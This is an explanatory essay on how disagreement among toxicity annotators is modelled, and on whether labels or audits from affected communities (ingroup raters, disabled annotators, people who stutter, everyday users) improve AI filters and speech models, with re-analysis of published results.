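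*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) found that such a model matched or outperformed its baselines on seven subjective tasks. The model was also better than the usual measures of uncertainty at predicting which items annotators would disagree on.

These predictions make it possible to estimate how members of the targeted group would rate posts that none of them has seen. *When the Majority is Wrong* did this in 2023 with two models. One predicts which group a post targets, and the other predicts how a given annotator would rate the post from 0 to 4, based on a written description of that person's demographics and experiences online. The system then looks up the predicted ratings of annotators who belong to the targeted group.

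The baseline used only the text. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.88 points on average, compared with 0.69 for the new system, an improvement of 22%. For the average rating among members of the targeted group, the error fell from 0.76 to 0.59, also 22%. The error in predicting how widely annotators' ratings would vary fell by 33%. An annotator's race, the social media they used, and whether they considered toxic posts a problem together predicted ratings about as well as a full demographic profile. A project could therefore avoid asking people about their sexuality or gender identity.

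The system has two serious weaknesses. In a check of 100 posts, it identified the targeted groups exactly in only 58 and at least partly in 81, and when it picks the wrong group, it uses the wrong people's views. It also predicted some annotators' views much less accurately than others'. Its error for transgender annotators was above 1.24, nearly twice the overall figure, so it would be a poor guide to their views on posts about transgender people.

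### Jury learning

Gordon and colleagues let the developer decide openly whose views count. Their system works as follows:

1. The developer allocates the seats on a jury, usually 12. For example, half might go to women and a third to Black annotators.
2. The system fills the seats at random with people from the dataset who fit the description.
3. A per-annotator model predicts each juror's rating, and the system averages the ratings.
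4. The system repeats this with 100 different juries and takes the median of their averages.

For a post $x$, with $J_t$ as the $t$-th jury and $\hat{y}_j(x)$ as the predicted rating from juror $j$, the verdict is

$$\hat{y}(x) = \operatorname*{median}_{t=1,\dots,100}\left(\frac{1}{12}\sum_{j \in J_t}\hat{y}_j(x)\right)$$

The median keeps a few unusual juries from deciding the result.

Suppose other annotators would rate the example post as their three counterparts did, with an average of 2.67 for the ingroup and 4.33 for the outgroup. An evenly split jury would average 3.5. With nine ingroup jurors the average is 3.08, so the post still counts as toxic. With ten it is 2.94, and the post no longer does. About a third of the randomly drawn juries with ten ingroup jurors would still call the post toxic, and the system also reports that share.

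The system can also work out the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict. If the jury had six ingroup and six outgroup jurors, for example, a developer might have to give the ingroup four more seats to reverse the verdict. Someone whose post was removed could use this to see how much the decision depended on the choice of jury.

Gordon and colleagues tested the jury model on 107,620 comments rated from 0 to 4 by a pool of 17,280 people. An ordinary classifier's predictions of individual annotators' ratings were off by 0.90 points on average, and the jury model's by 0.61. A version given annotators' demographics but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modelling individuals. The ordinary classifier was also much less accurate for Black annotators (an average error of 1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83). The jury model's average errors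 for the two groups were 0.65 and 0.62.

They then asked 18 content moderators to compose juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 usable juries, the proportion of non-white members was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators, and the proportion of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. On average, switching from the ordinary classifier to one of these juries changed 13.6% of decisions, mostly on comments that divided annotators more than usual.

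This shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better, because nobody asked the people affected to judge them. The people who chose the juries were moderators, 12 of them white. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could also fill a jury with racists, and recommend that platforms publish the make-up of their juries. The jury metaphor can also mislead, because these jurors never see the post or argue about it, as real jurors would with a case, and may not know that a model is predicting their votes.

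### What has held up since

The language models in these early studies are now dated, but later work supports predicting individual annotators' labels. In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) report on a competition in which 15 teams predicted people's judgements of sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and logical inference. Teams could predict the distribution of labels, each annotator's label, or both. The three best teams overall predicted each annotator's label first and built the distributions from those predictions.

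The winning team gained a lot by showing its language model examples of how an annotator had labelled other items, and almost nothing by adding the annotator's demographics. One team with a smaller model did benefit from adding nationality and ethnicity. Xu and Jurgens find that group identity helps to explain labels on some socially charged tasks but doesn't reliably predict how an individual will label an item.

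The competition also showed that individual annotators' labels are hard to predict when there are many annotators. On the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators, the winner got 28.9% of individual labels wrong. Always guessing the most common label was wrong 31.6% of the time, and no other team did significantly better than this baseline. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show whether a model can predict the labels of community members who have never labelled anything.

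*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a newer model that predicted ratings at least as well as jury learning on every dataset tested and trained about twice as fast. Its advantage was clearest on a safety dataset where annotators often disagreed. The two performed about equally well on toxicity.

Another approach is to group annotators who tend to agree. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, measure how often each pair of annotators agrees on the items both have labelled, then use an algorithm to sort the annotators into clusters. Each cluster gets its own label for every item. In a Nigerian Pidgin dataset, 11 annotators formed three clusters. The method needs no personal information beyond an anonymous ID, and it needs far fewer outputs than a model of every annotator. Across 40 datasets in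 18 languages, it predicted labels better than either majority voting or modelling each annotator separately.

But Belay and colleagues scored their models against majority-vote labels, so the gains don't show that the method preserves minority views. In the example, suppose the ingroup member who rated the post 4 usually agrees with the outsiders. The clusters might then be the two ingroup members who chose 2, the third ingroup member with one outsider, and the other two outsiders. The final vote would label the post toxic, by two clusters to one. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* had criticised scoring models against majority-vote labels two years earlier. The 2025 competition avoided the problem by comparing predictions with the full distribution of labels or with each person's own label.

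### Is consensus an illusion?

The choice of rule reflects a dispute about what a label is. Munir and colleagues argue that developers create ground truth, rather than discover it, when they decide whom to hire, what to ask and how to merge the answers. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues for keeping disagreement in the data, because a text can have more than one plausible reading.

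*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* distinguishes two meanings of "bias", statistical deviation and prejudice. An annotator whose ratings are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but may be the only one who understands the text's dialect, in which case the average may reflect prejudice. The paper also cites an experiment on apparently factual labels, in which people were less likely to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. If the purpose of a label changes people's answers, it is hard to argue that they are all reporting the same fact.

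Others argue that much disagreement is just carelessness. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four tasks, and other studies that found annotators choosing labels to maximise their pay. Someone who calls a post toxic one day and harmless the next may be torn, but their labels are weak evidence of a minority viewpoint.

The classic method for dealing with such errors is Dawid and Skene's, from 1979. It assumes that each item has one true label, which nobody can see, and that each annotator has a characteristic pattern of errors, $a_j$. It then looks for the error patterns that make the observed labels most likely, by maximising

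$$\prod_i \left(\sum_c \pi_c \prod_{j \in A_i} P(y_{ij} \mid c, a_j)\right)$$

where $c$ runs through the possible true labels and $\pi_c$ is the share of items that have label $c$.

The algorithm makes an initial estimate of the true labels, estimates how reliable each annotator is, uses those reliability estimates to improve the labels, and repeats. This works well when annotators' errors are independent. But if ingroup members regularly disagree with a larger outgroup, the algorithm can rate the ingroup members as unreliable and give their votes less weight.

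The argument against a single truth is convincing for posts on which informed people disagree. But its strongest form, that no label is ever wrong, would undermine the complaint that led to much of this research. It implies that outsiders who mark harmless African American English as offensive have not made a mistake. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* makes the more defensible claim that there is sometimes no ground truth.

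### Telling error from a difference of view

People who believe in a single true label count an annotation as an error if it differs from the label best supported by the evidence. Those who reject that view can't treat disagreement itself as a sign of poor work, so they need another test. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* lists several. A project can mix in items so clear that no reasonable person would disagree, check whether an annotator finished implausibly fast, or check whether their answers to related questions are consistent.

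Asking annotators for their reasons is slower but more informative. For the VariErr dataset, four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained their choices. They then judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations was valid, including their own. If an annotator rejects their own explanation, the label was probably a mistake. If others accept an explanation for a label they didn't choose, the item probably has more than one reasonable answer.

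Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, try to satisfy both sides with a statistical model that looks for careless annotators but allows each group its own true label. An annotator $j$ from group $k$ gives the group's label, $T_{ik}$, with probability $\theta_j$ and otherwise answers according to a personal habit, $\xi_j$. The probability that this annotator gives item $i$ the label $y$ is therefore

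$$P(A_{ij}=y) = \theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[T_{ik}=y] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(y)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[T_{ik}=y]$ is 1 if $y$ is the group's label and 0 if not. In the example, the model would probably infer "not toxic" for the ingroup and "toxic" for the outgroup.

Ivey and colleagues tested the model on simulated data, where they knew the right answers. They created 150 annotators, about 20% of them in a minority group, and varied how often the two groups truly disagreed. As disagreement grew, majority voting and the Dawid–Skene method became worse at recovering the minority's labels, while the new model recovered most of them. Its estimates of how careful each annotator was correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an established method that assumes one true label. A developer who used MACE might therefore dismiss careful annotators because their group sees the items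 differently. The new model performed poorly on very small groups unless many people labelled each item.

The new model did less well on real data. Classifiers trained on its labels were better at predicting how different groups judged politeness, but the choice of method made no significant difference for offensiveness, the task closest to toxicity. Ivey and colleagues suggest that people disagreed about what was offensive, but not along the demographic lines in the data. For instance, only some people objected to swearing in a friendly message.

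The model also assumes that everyone in a group would give the same answer if they were paying attention. Under that assumption, the ingroup member who rated the example post 4 must have been careless, which repeats the original mistake within the group. Looser quality checks let in more spam, but *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) reports that spam filtering distorts the distribution of labels.

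A deployed filter has to remove a post or leave it up, however its training data record disagreement. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* acknowledges that models still typically give one output, and that researchers have no good way to evaluate it except by comparing it with an averaged label. *When the Majority is Wrong* proposes sending posts to a human moderator when the targeted group is likely to disagree with the majority, but the moderator then faces the same choice. Keeping every label at least makes the choice reversible. A developer who stored all six ratings, and who gave each one, can quickly switch from a majority vote to the ingroup's judgment. If only the label "toxic" was stored, the developer would have to find the annotators and collect the ratings again.

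## What community labels do to a model's accuracy

A developer who has kept ingroup and outgroup ratings separate can train the same model on each set and compare the results. Suvarna and colleagues did this with *ModelCitizens*, one of the most direct tests of whether a toxicity filter improves when the targeted group supplies the labels. The filter improved a great deal with the targeted group's labels, but training on outsiders' labels produced most of the same improvement.

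### The posts and the raters

The posts in *ModelCitizens* are machine-generated. They include 2,520 statements from ToxiGen, an earlier collection of sentences about minorities, some hateful and some harmless. One reads "All asians love kung fu movies." The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write two Reddit-style conversations around each statement, one hostile and one benign. After they removed the implausible conversations, 4,302 remained, which together with the original statements made 6,822 posts.

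The researchers recruited 828 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for online studies, to rate how toxic posts were to the groups they concerned. Each post concerned one of eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Three raters from that group and three from outside it rated each post, for a total of about 40,000 ratings.

The wording gives the ingroup a natural advantage. Members can consult their own reactions, while outsiders have to guess at someone else's.

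The dataset's text is machine-generated, and what a language model writes about Black people differs from what a Black person writes to friends. The results therefore provide little evidence about the harmless African American English posts that filters wrongly remove.

### Missed harm and amplified harm

The group and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Suvarna and colleagues divide these disagreements into missed harm, where the group finds a post toxic but outsiders do not, and amplified harm, where the reverse is true.

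Amplified harm was more common than missed harm, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people, and it was also high in posts about Black people. In posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian raters saw. The two kinds of disagreement were closer to balanced in posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

A developer therefore couldn't correct outsiders' labels by making the filter more lenient for all posts. That would bring it closer to the group's view on posts about women but further from it on posts about Asian people.

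Adding a conversation reduced disagreement between community members and outsiders about posts concerning Asian and Black people, but increased it for posts concerning the other six groups, mainly because outsiders missed more harm.

Some of the 27.5% is probably due to chance. Raters agreed only moderately on posts about each group (Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.30 to 0.47), and two separate trios of ingroup members would also disagree on some posts. Suvarna and colleagues don't report how often that would happen. They did find that the two sides' ratings differed by more than chance would explain, though the evidence was weaker for posts about Latino and Mexican people.

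### How much the choice of raters added

For the main experiment, the researchers set aside 669 posts for testing and used the other 6,153 to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, a small, openly available language model from Meta. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. They fine-tuned the model separately on the ingroup's labels, the outgroup's labels, and a majority vote of both.

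| Labels used in fine-tuning | Accuracy | Test posts right, of 669 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 430 |
| Outgroup | 72.3% | 484 |
| Pooled | 74.9% | 501 |
| Ingroup | 75.2% | 503 |

Accuracy rose by 10.9 percentage points, from 64.3% to 75.2%. But outgroup labels alone raised it by 8.0 points, so nearly three-quarters of the gain came from training on ratings of this kind of post, regardless of who gave them. Accuracy also rose when the researchers went from using a quarter of the training posts to half, and again when they used them all.

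What remains for the choice of raters is a lead of 19 posts over outgroup labels and 2 posts over pooled labels. To judge whether 19 is a lot, one needs to know how much a score would vary if the researchers had happened to draw a different test set. For one score of 75.2% on 669 posts, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.752 \times 0.248}{669}} \approx 0.017$$

or about 1.7 percentage points. If the two scores came from unrelated sets of posts, the gap between them would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, and a lead of 2.9 points would be unremarkable.

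However, both models judged the same posts. Both are likely to get an ambiguous post wrong and an obvious one right, so much of the random variation from the choice of posts cancels out. The proper comparison uses only the posts that one model got right and the other got wrong.

Suvarna and colleagues give only the total number of posts each model got right, which isn't enough to tell whether the ingroup-trained model's 19-post lead over the outgroup-trained model is statistically significant. That depends on how many posts only one of the two models got right. If the ingroup-trained model alone was right on 30 posts and the outgroup-trained model alone on 11, a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 200 tries. If the numbers were 70 and 51, it would do so about one time in ten. The two-post lead over pooled labels is too small to be significant whatever the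 split.

A paired test still wouldn't account for chance variation in training, because fine-tuning the same model twice can give slightly different results. The researchers report one score for each set of labels. A run took about 30 minutes on two graphics processors, so repeating each one several times would have taken little computing time.

### Testing on the group's own labels

The comparison is also circular. The test used the ingroup's ratings as gold labels, so it measured how well each model predicted those ratings. The model trained on them would be expected to score higher.

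If the two groups disagreed on test posts as often as they did elsewhere, a filter that reproduced the outgroup's labels perfectly would score about 72.5% when tested against the ingroup's labels, however sensible its decisions were. A filter that reproduced the ingroup's labels perfectly would get the same score when tested against the outgroup's.

Each rater gave almost 50 ratings on average, so many of them probably rated both training and test posts. A model could have learned a few individuals' habits as well as their group's views.

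The experiment is still useful to a platform that has already decided to follow the targeted group's judgement, because it shows how well outsiders can stand in for that group. Here they come within about three points. But the experiment can't support Suvarna and colleagues' stronger suggestion that ingroup labels may be a more reliable signal of toxicity, because it defines toxicity as whatever the ingroup reported. Scoring all three models against both sets of labels would have been more informative. So would asking new members of each group to judge the posts on which the models differed, without telling them which model had made which decision.

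### What changed in the filter's decisions

Accuracy counts missed abuse and false alarms alike. Suvarna and colleagues also report F1, a score that ignores the harmless posts a filter correctly leaves alone:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{toxic posts caught}}{2 \times \text{toxic posts caught} + \text{harmless posts flagged} + \text{toxic posts missed}}$$

Calculations from the accuracy and F1 scores show that the original model caught 219 toxic posts and the model fine-tuned on ingroup labels caught 211. The fine-tuned model also flagged 81 fewer harmless posts, so the net gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms.

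The same calculation changes the comparison with larger models. The fine-tuned filter beat the best of them, OpenAI's o4-mini, by 5.5 points in accuracy but only 0.6 points in F1 (71.8 to 71.2). The OpenAI model caught about 40 more toxic posts and flagged about 77 more harmless ones. Which is better depends on how a community weighs missed toxic posts against wrongly flagged harmless ones. The larger models were current in 2025 and companies have since replaced them, so the ranking doesn't show how the filter would compare with today's models.

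A drop in false alarms could mean that the filter had learned what each group finds harmful, or just that it had become less likely to flag anything. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) shows a similar ambiguity in AI judges told to rate texts as a person with a given demographic profile would. For politeness, the profiles brought some judges closer to the group's ratings, but only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the judge in the direction in which that group differed from the average person. The judges had been underestimating politeness in general, and almost any profile raised their ratings.

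Posts about Asian people would be a good place to look for the same problem in *ModelCitizens*, because there the group saw more harm than outsiders did. A filter that had learned the group's view should flag more of those posts than one that had learned from outsiders. The published results don't include that comparison. They give accuracy by group only for the filter with ingroup labels, and the percentages imply the following numbers of test posts:

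| Group | Test posts | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 90 | 66.7% | 77.8% |
| Black | 71 | 59.2% | 71.8% |
| Jewish | 84 | 63.1% | 67.9% |
| Latino | 68 | 57.4% | 67.6% |
| LGBTQ+ | 66 | 53.0% | 71.2% |
| Mexican | 87 | 67.8% | 79.3% |
| Muslim | 96 | 67.7% | 75.0% |
| Women | 107 | 72.0% | 85.0% |

Accuracy rose for every group, but the filter got 12 more posts right for LGBTQ+ people and only 4 more for Jewish people. Each score after fine-tuning has a standard error of 3 to 6 points, so the order of the groups could easily change with another test set. o4-mini beat the filter by two posts on those about Black people, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash beat it by one on those about Latino people, but differences this small mean little given the standard errors.

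The researchers also tested the fine-tuned filter on three outside datasets, whose gold labels did not come from the *ModelCitizens* raters. Its F1 score rose from 70.1 to 74.2 on ToxiGen posts about groups that the training data had left out. On HateModerate, which tests whether a filter follows Facebook's moderation rules, it rose from 74.3 to 76.0. On Counter-Context, a collection of hate speech in conversation, it rose from 49.7 to 53.8.

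These gains are modest, but they suggest that the filter learned something beyond the tastes of 828 people. They don't show that it learned this from the ingroup labels, because the researchers didn't test the models trained on outgroup or pooled labels on these datasets.

### Changing the raters and keeping one judge

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to gender-related prompts. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on each group's ratings, comparing women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White with Black participants, using equal numbers of ratings in each comparison. They kept the training method the same and repeated every comparison with seven different models. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller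 OpenAI model, scored all the outputs, so no group's model was scored against that group's own labels.

Training on women's ratings produced answers that were 0.035 less toxic on the study's scale than training on men's, a small but statistically significant difference. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, and training on majority votes lowered it by 0.158. The rule for combining ratings therefore seems to have mattered more than whether women or men supplied them.

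The other two contrasts concerned emotional awareness. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Both differences were again significant. The effects were specific to the quality people had rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings made no significant difference to emotional awareness.

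Ali and colleagues describe the higher scores as improvements, but this is hard to accept when comparing the models trained on White and Black participants' ratings. Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White participants had, so the groups had different standards. The scores came from GPT-4o-mini, which used another standard. Its ratings agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but nobody asked the Black participants whether they found the model trained on their ratings less emotionally aware. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour. It doesn't show which model served its raters better, because using a single judge removes the circularity only by introducing another point of view.

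### Disabled annotators compared with GPT-4o

Another option is to let other members of the affected group judge the labels. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, did this for subtle prejudice against disabled people.

Researchers had GPT-4o write seven short stories, each about a character with a different kind of disability, and kept only stories in which at least two of three pilot readers with that disability found ableism. Next, 110 disabled people marked the ableist phrases in the story about their own disability, explained the problem and rewrote the sentence. The researchers merged this work into one set of annotations per story, which included every phrase that at least two people had marked for a similar reason. GPT-4o produced its own set. More than 100 other disabled people then reviewed both sets in random order,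 believing that an AI had written both.

The reviewers agreed with the human and AI annotations equally often, 72.3% of the time on average. They tended to rate the human annotations slightly higher for finding ableist phrases and the AI's slightly higher for corrections, but neither difference was statistically significant. When asked for an overall favourite, 43.9% chose the AI's annotations, 23.4% chose the human ones, and the rest had no preference.

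This casts doubt on the idea that lived experience necessarily produces better labels. The reviewers belonged to the affected group and didn't know which set came from disabled people, so the study avoids the circularity of *ModelCitizens*. The community's annotations still had no measurable advantage.

The overall preference is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the two sets of labels differed in more than their source. The "human" annotator was a composite of many people's answers. GPT-4o drafted this annotator's explanations and corrections, and the researchers then edited them to restore the participants' wording. Reviewers complained that this set was wordy and that its corrections didn't always match its explanations, as one might expect of text combined from several people. They liked the AI's set for being concise and consistent, but found it cold at times, and one reviewer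 objected that it had removed a character's deafness from the story.

The scoring also did not penalize either set for ableism it had overlooked, because reviewers rated only the sentences that an annotator had flagged. Yet noticing what others overlook is supposed to be the main strength of annotators from the group. People within the group also disagreed. One story described a blind woman who felt a sense of accomplishment as her coffee brewed, and a third of the reviewers considered the line ableist.

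Smith and colleagues did not train a model on either set, so their result concerns the quality of the labels, not the accuracy of a model trained on them.

### Photographs and generated images

Research on images has fewer relevant results. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected ratings of how safe AI-generated images were from people of different genders, ages and ethnicities. The researchers then told a small AI model to rate the images as a member of a particular group would, such as an Asian woman of Generation X. This brought the model's ratings only slightly closer to the group's, and not consistently, so the model would be of little use to a developer as a substitute for recruiting people from the community.

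The VizWiz dataset consists of photographs taken by blind people and labelled by sighted crowdworkers. Tang, Li and Wu (2026), in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, report that the crowdworkers and the project's own experts disagreed more than 40% of the time about whether a photo had privacy or quality problems. Annotators gave unanimous answers to only 9% of the questions about the photos. The labels were unreliable partly because sighted workers were unsure which details a blind person would want to know. Blind people could tell them, even though they can't label the photos by sight. These figures don't show how much such guidance would affect a model's accuracy, which could only be measured by training one.

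### Stuttered speech

A community may give a dataset missing examples, better labels for existing ones, or both. These contributions are hard to separate in translation, because people who don't speak a language can't label its sentences at all. They are easier to separate in research on stuttered speech, because people who don't stutter can transcribe recordings of people who do, though not always correctly.

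New recordings greatly improve accuracy. The StammerTalk collection contains 50 hours of Mandarin speech from 72 people, according to *Our Collective Voices*. In *Learning from Real Stuttering*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a version of these recordings called AS-70 to fine-tune ten speech-recognition models. They kept each model's settings fixed and varied only the training data. Whisper large-v3, a widely used OpenAI model, originally had a character error rate of 21.11%, meaning about 21 characters were wrong, missing or added for every 100 in the correct transcript. Fine-tuning on the real recordings reduced the rate to 5.58%, and the other nine models also improved.

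This improvement comes mostly from the community's speech, and its judgement contributes little, if anything. According to Tang and colleagues, professional annotators who do not stutter labelled AS-70. The reviewers were supervisors who do not stutter and one researcher who does.

Lu and colleagues also trained the models on artificial stuttered speech alone, and Whisper's error rate fell to 6.14% or 6.74%, depending on the speech generator. Both generators gave more than nine-tenths of the improvement that real recordings did. The community was still needed, because both generators had learned to produce stuttered speech from the same real recordings.

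A smaller version of Whisper had an error rate of 8.84% when the researchers trained it on each real recording twice, and 7.73% or 8.25% when they added artificial speech instead, so it benefited from greater variety and not just from more training. Whisper large-v3's error rate on the fluent parts of the recordings fell from 11.95% to 4.80%, so some of the improvement came from adapting to these speakers and recordings in general.

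The evidence about judgement comes from relabelling. SEP-28k contains more than 28,000 three-second clips from podcasts with people who stutter, but its original annotators apparently did not stutter. In *J-j-j-just Stutter* (Sridhar and Wu, 2025), the first author, who stutters, listened to a sample of about 2,600 clips and changed the labels on 653, about a quarter. Many of the mistakes came from annotators taking ordinary hesitation for stuttering. A drawn-out "ummmm" can be either, so the first author relied on clues such as a strained voice or a change in breathing.

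The sample was skewed toward clips on which the original annotators had agreed unanimously, so their agreement didn't guarantee that they were right. But most of the corrections rest on one listener's judgement, and Tang and colleagues found that people who stutter often disagree with one another about what they hear. Sridhar and Wu didn't retrain a model on the new labels, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

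Their work did change what counted as accurate. They scored two versions of Whisper against transcripts that left out the stuttering and against word-for-word transcripts that kept it, since some people who stutter want a transcript to show how they spoke. The newer version was better on every type of stutter when scored against the cleaned-up transcripts, but worse at recording repeated words, among the most common forms of stuttering, when scored against the word-for-word ones.

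## How affected people audit a model's outputs

A community can relabel a dataset only if it has access to it, and companies seldom release theirs. An audit often requires access only to the finished model. The auditor gives the model inputs and checks the outputs for signs that it treats some people worse than others. Researchers, journalists and companies' own staff carry out most formal audits. They can test a system thoroughly but may not know where to look, while the people it harms encounter its mistakes in daily life.

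### The steps of an audit

Suppose members of a group suspect that a toxicity filter removes friendly posts that contain a reclaimed slur. A full audit would go roughly like this:

1. They choose what to probe, in this case friendly posts that contain the slur.
2. They run a few posts through the filter and inspect the results.
3. They form a suspicion, perhaps that the filter reacts to the word regardless of the rest of the sentence.
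4. They gather cases, including pairs of posts that are identical except for that word.
5. They compare notes with other members, who may have seen different results or may not mind the removals.
6. Someone else repeats the tests and looks for counterexamples.
7. They report their findings to the developer, a regulator or the public.

Real audits often skip steps or go back to earlier ones. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes four broader phases: someone starts the audit, word spreads, people test possible explanations, and ideally someone fixes the problem, though some audits end well before that.

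Audits also differ in who decides what to test. On social media, whoever notices something odd decides. Contest organisers choose the system, and workshop organisers often choose the examples as well.

### Audits that nobody planned

Shen and colleagues use the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for cases where people detect and investigate a system's harmful behaviour while using it for ordinary purposes. For example, small-business owners worked together to test whether Yelp's review filter was biased against businesses that didn't buy advertising. A group of YouTubers investigated why videos with LGBTQ+ content were losing their advertising income.

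The best-known case began on 18 September 2020, when Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted a picture on Twitter of himself and a Black colleague whose face Zoom had failed to recognise. Twitter's software, which automatically cropped large pictures to fit the page, showed only Madland. Other users then tested the software. In one test, they put photographs of Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of an image too tall to show in full, and the crop showed McConnell regardless of which man was at the top.

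Swapping the faces ruled out a simple preference for the top or bottom of an image. But two photographs can also differ in lighting, background or expression, so a single pair can't establish a racial bias. Individual examples can also mislead users about gender bias. One user noticed that Twitter had cropped the heads of both women out of a picture of two women and two men, yet the algorithm tended to favour women, according to Lam, Pan and colleagues in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*.

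Twitter had tested its image-cropping algorithm for bias before using it. On 1 October 2020 the company apologised and explained that the algorithm looked for the part of a picture most likely to draw people's eyes. It removed the algorithm in May 2021. Researchers later confirmed the disparity with a formal statistical analysis.

Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, collected 17,984 tweets about this case and three others.

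| Case | Tweets | What users reported | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter image cropping | 11,323 | Previews favoured lighter-skinned faces | Twitter apologised, dropped the algorithm and held a public contest to find bias |
| ImageNet Roulette | 2,813 | An art project built to expose bias gave people's photos racist and sexist labels | ImageNet, the image collection behind it, shrank by about 600,000 images |
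| Apple Card | 2,408 | Husbands got much higher credit limits than their wives | New York's financial regulator investigated and found no illegal discrimination |
| Portrait AI | 1,440 | An app that redraws photos as paintings made people of colour look white | The app's description gained an apology, but the problem remained when the study came out |

Most participants posted a single tweet. Some tweets proposed an explanation or supplied evidence, but many just passed the news on, put it in a wider context or expressed anger. Li and colleagues argue that spreading the news and expressing outrage were especially important in getting a response. This may help explain why Portrait AI had the weakest result, since it never had the burst of attention that the other three did and few news outlets covered it. The Apple Card complaint came from a well-known programmer, and Apple co-founder Steve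 Wozniak backed it up. A group without famous members may have to wait much longer for an answer.

The Apple Card case may have been a false alarm. Couples could compare their credit limits but couldn't see how the bank calculated them. The regulator blamed the trouble on poor management of the card's launch, though one journalist objected that its investigation didn't meet modern auditing standards.

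Madland was not in the group that the cropping software disadvantaged, and anyone on Twitter could join in the auditing. The case is good evidence that ordinary users can find a bias that a company has missed, but weaker evidence that they are good at it because they belong to the affected group.

### Public contests

After the controversy over its cropping algorithm, Twitter published the code and invited people to look for further biases in a contest it called an algorithmic bias bounty, held in 2021 at DEF CON, a hackers' convention. Some successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning, and Twitter's researchers later acknowledged that a professional audit could not foresee every problem.

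Contests have since grown, and a later DEF CON event drew over 2,000 people, from professional hackers to students, who tried to make several big companies' chatbots produce outputs they shouldn't. A contest gives outsiders access they wouldn't normally have, and its organisers have at least agreed to read the entries. But it attracts people who enjoy breaking software, and they may have little in common with the people the software harms.

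### IndieLabel

Someone who wants to prove that a toxicity filter is consistently wrong about certain posts might have to label thousands of them. IndieLabel, a web tool developed at Stanford University, reduces the number to about 20. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) tested it on Perspective API, which scores how toxic a comment is. Publishers have used Perspective to flag comments for moderators or to reject them automatically.

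The user first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale, from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The sample covers the whole range of toxicity, with extra comments near the boundary between toxic and acceptable.

IndieLabel then predicts how the user would rate the rest of the dataset. It uses collaborative filtering, a technique also used for film recommendations. If two people have rated the same things similarly, one person's other ratings help to predict the other's. IndieLabel compares the user with the annotators whose ratings trained the filter, so it works only if the developers kept each annotator's ratings.

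A common form of collaborative filtering predicts user $u$'s rating of comment $c$ as

$$\hat{r}_{uc} = \mu + b_u + b_c + p_u \cdot q_c$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $b_u$ is how much harsher than average the user is, and $b_c$ is how much more toxic than average people find the comment. The last term multiplies two lists of numbers, one describing the user's tastes and the other the comment's features, to estimate how this user's reaction to this kind of comment differs from other people's.

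In an invented example, a comment contains a reclaimed slur, and toxicity is rated from 0 to 4. The average rating across all comments is 1.5, the user is slightly lenient (−0.2), and most people find this comment fairly toxic (+0.9). But annotators whose other ratings resemble this user's tend not to mind reclaimed slurs (−1.0). The user's predicted rating is therefore 1.5 − 0.2 + 0.9 − 1.0, or 1.2. If Perspective's score is equivalent to 2.6 and anything above 2 counts as toxic, Perspective has probably over-flagged the comment.

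Training the prediction model takes about 30 seconds, according to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022). The user then picks a topic from a menu or defines one by typing a few words. A chart shows where Perspective's ratings match the user's predicted ratings on that topic and where they differ. The user reads some of the comments, selects the most telling ones and explains in a report what is wrong. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

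Some apparent disagreements will be errors in the prediction. The jury model that Gordon and colleagues built for a similar purpose predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.61 points, also on a scale from 0 to 4. An error of that size would not explain the gap of 1.4 points in the example, but it could explain a gap of half a point. Users can catch such errors only in the comments they open and read. The method is also likely to work worst for people whose views few annotators share, and they may have the most to complain about.

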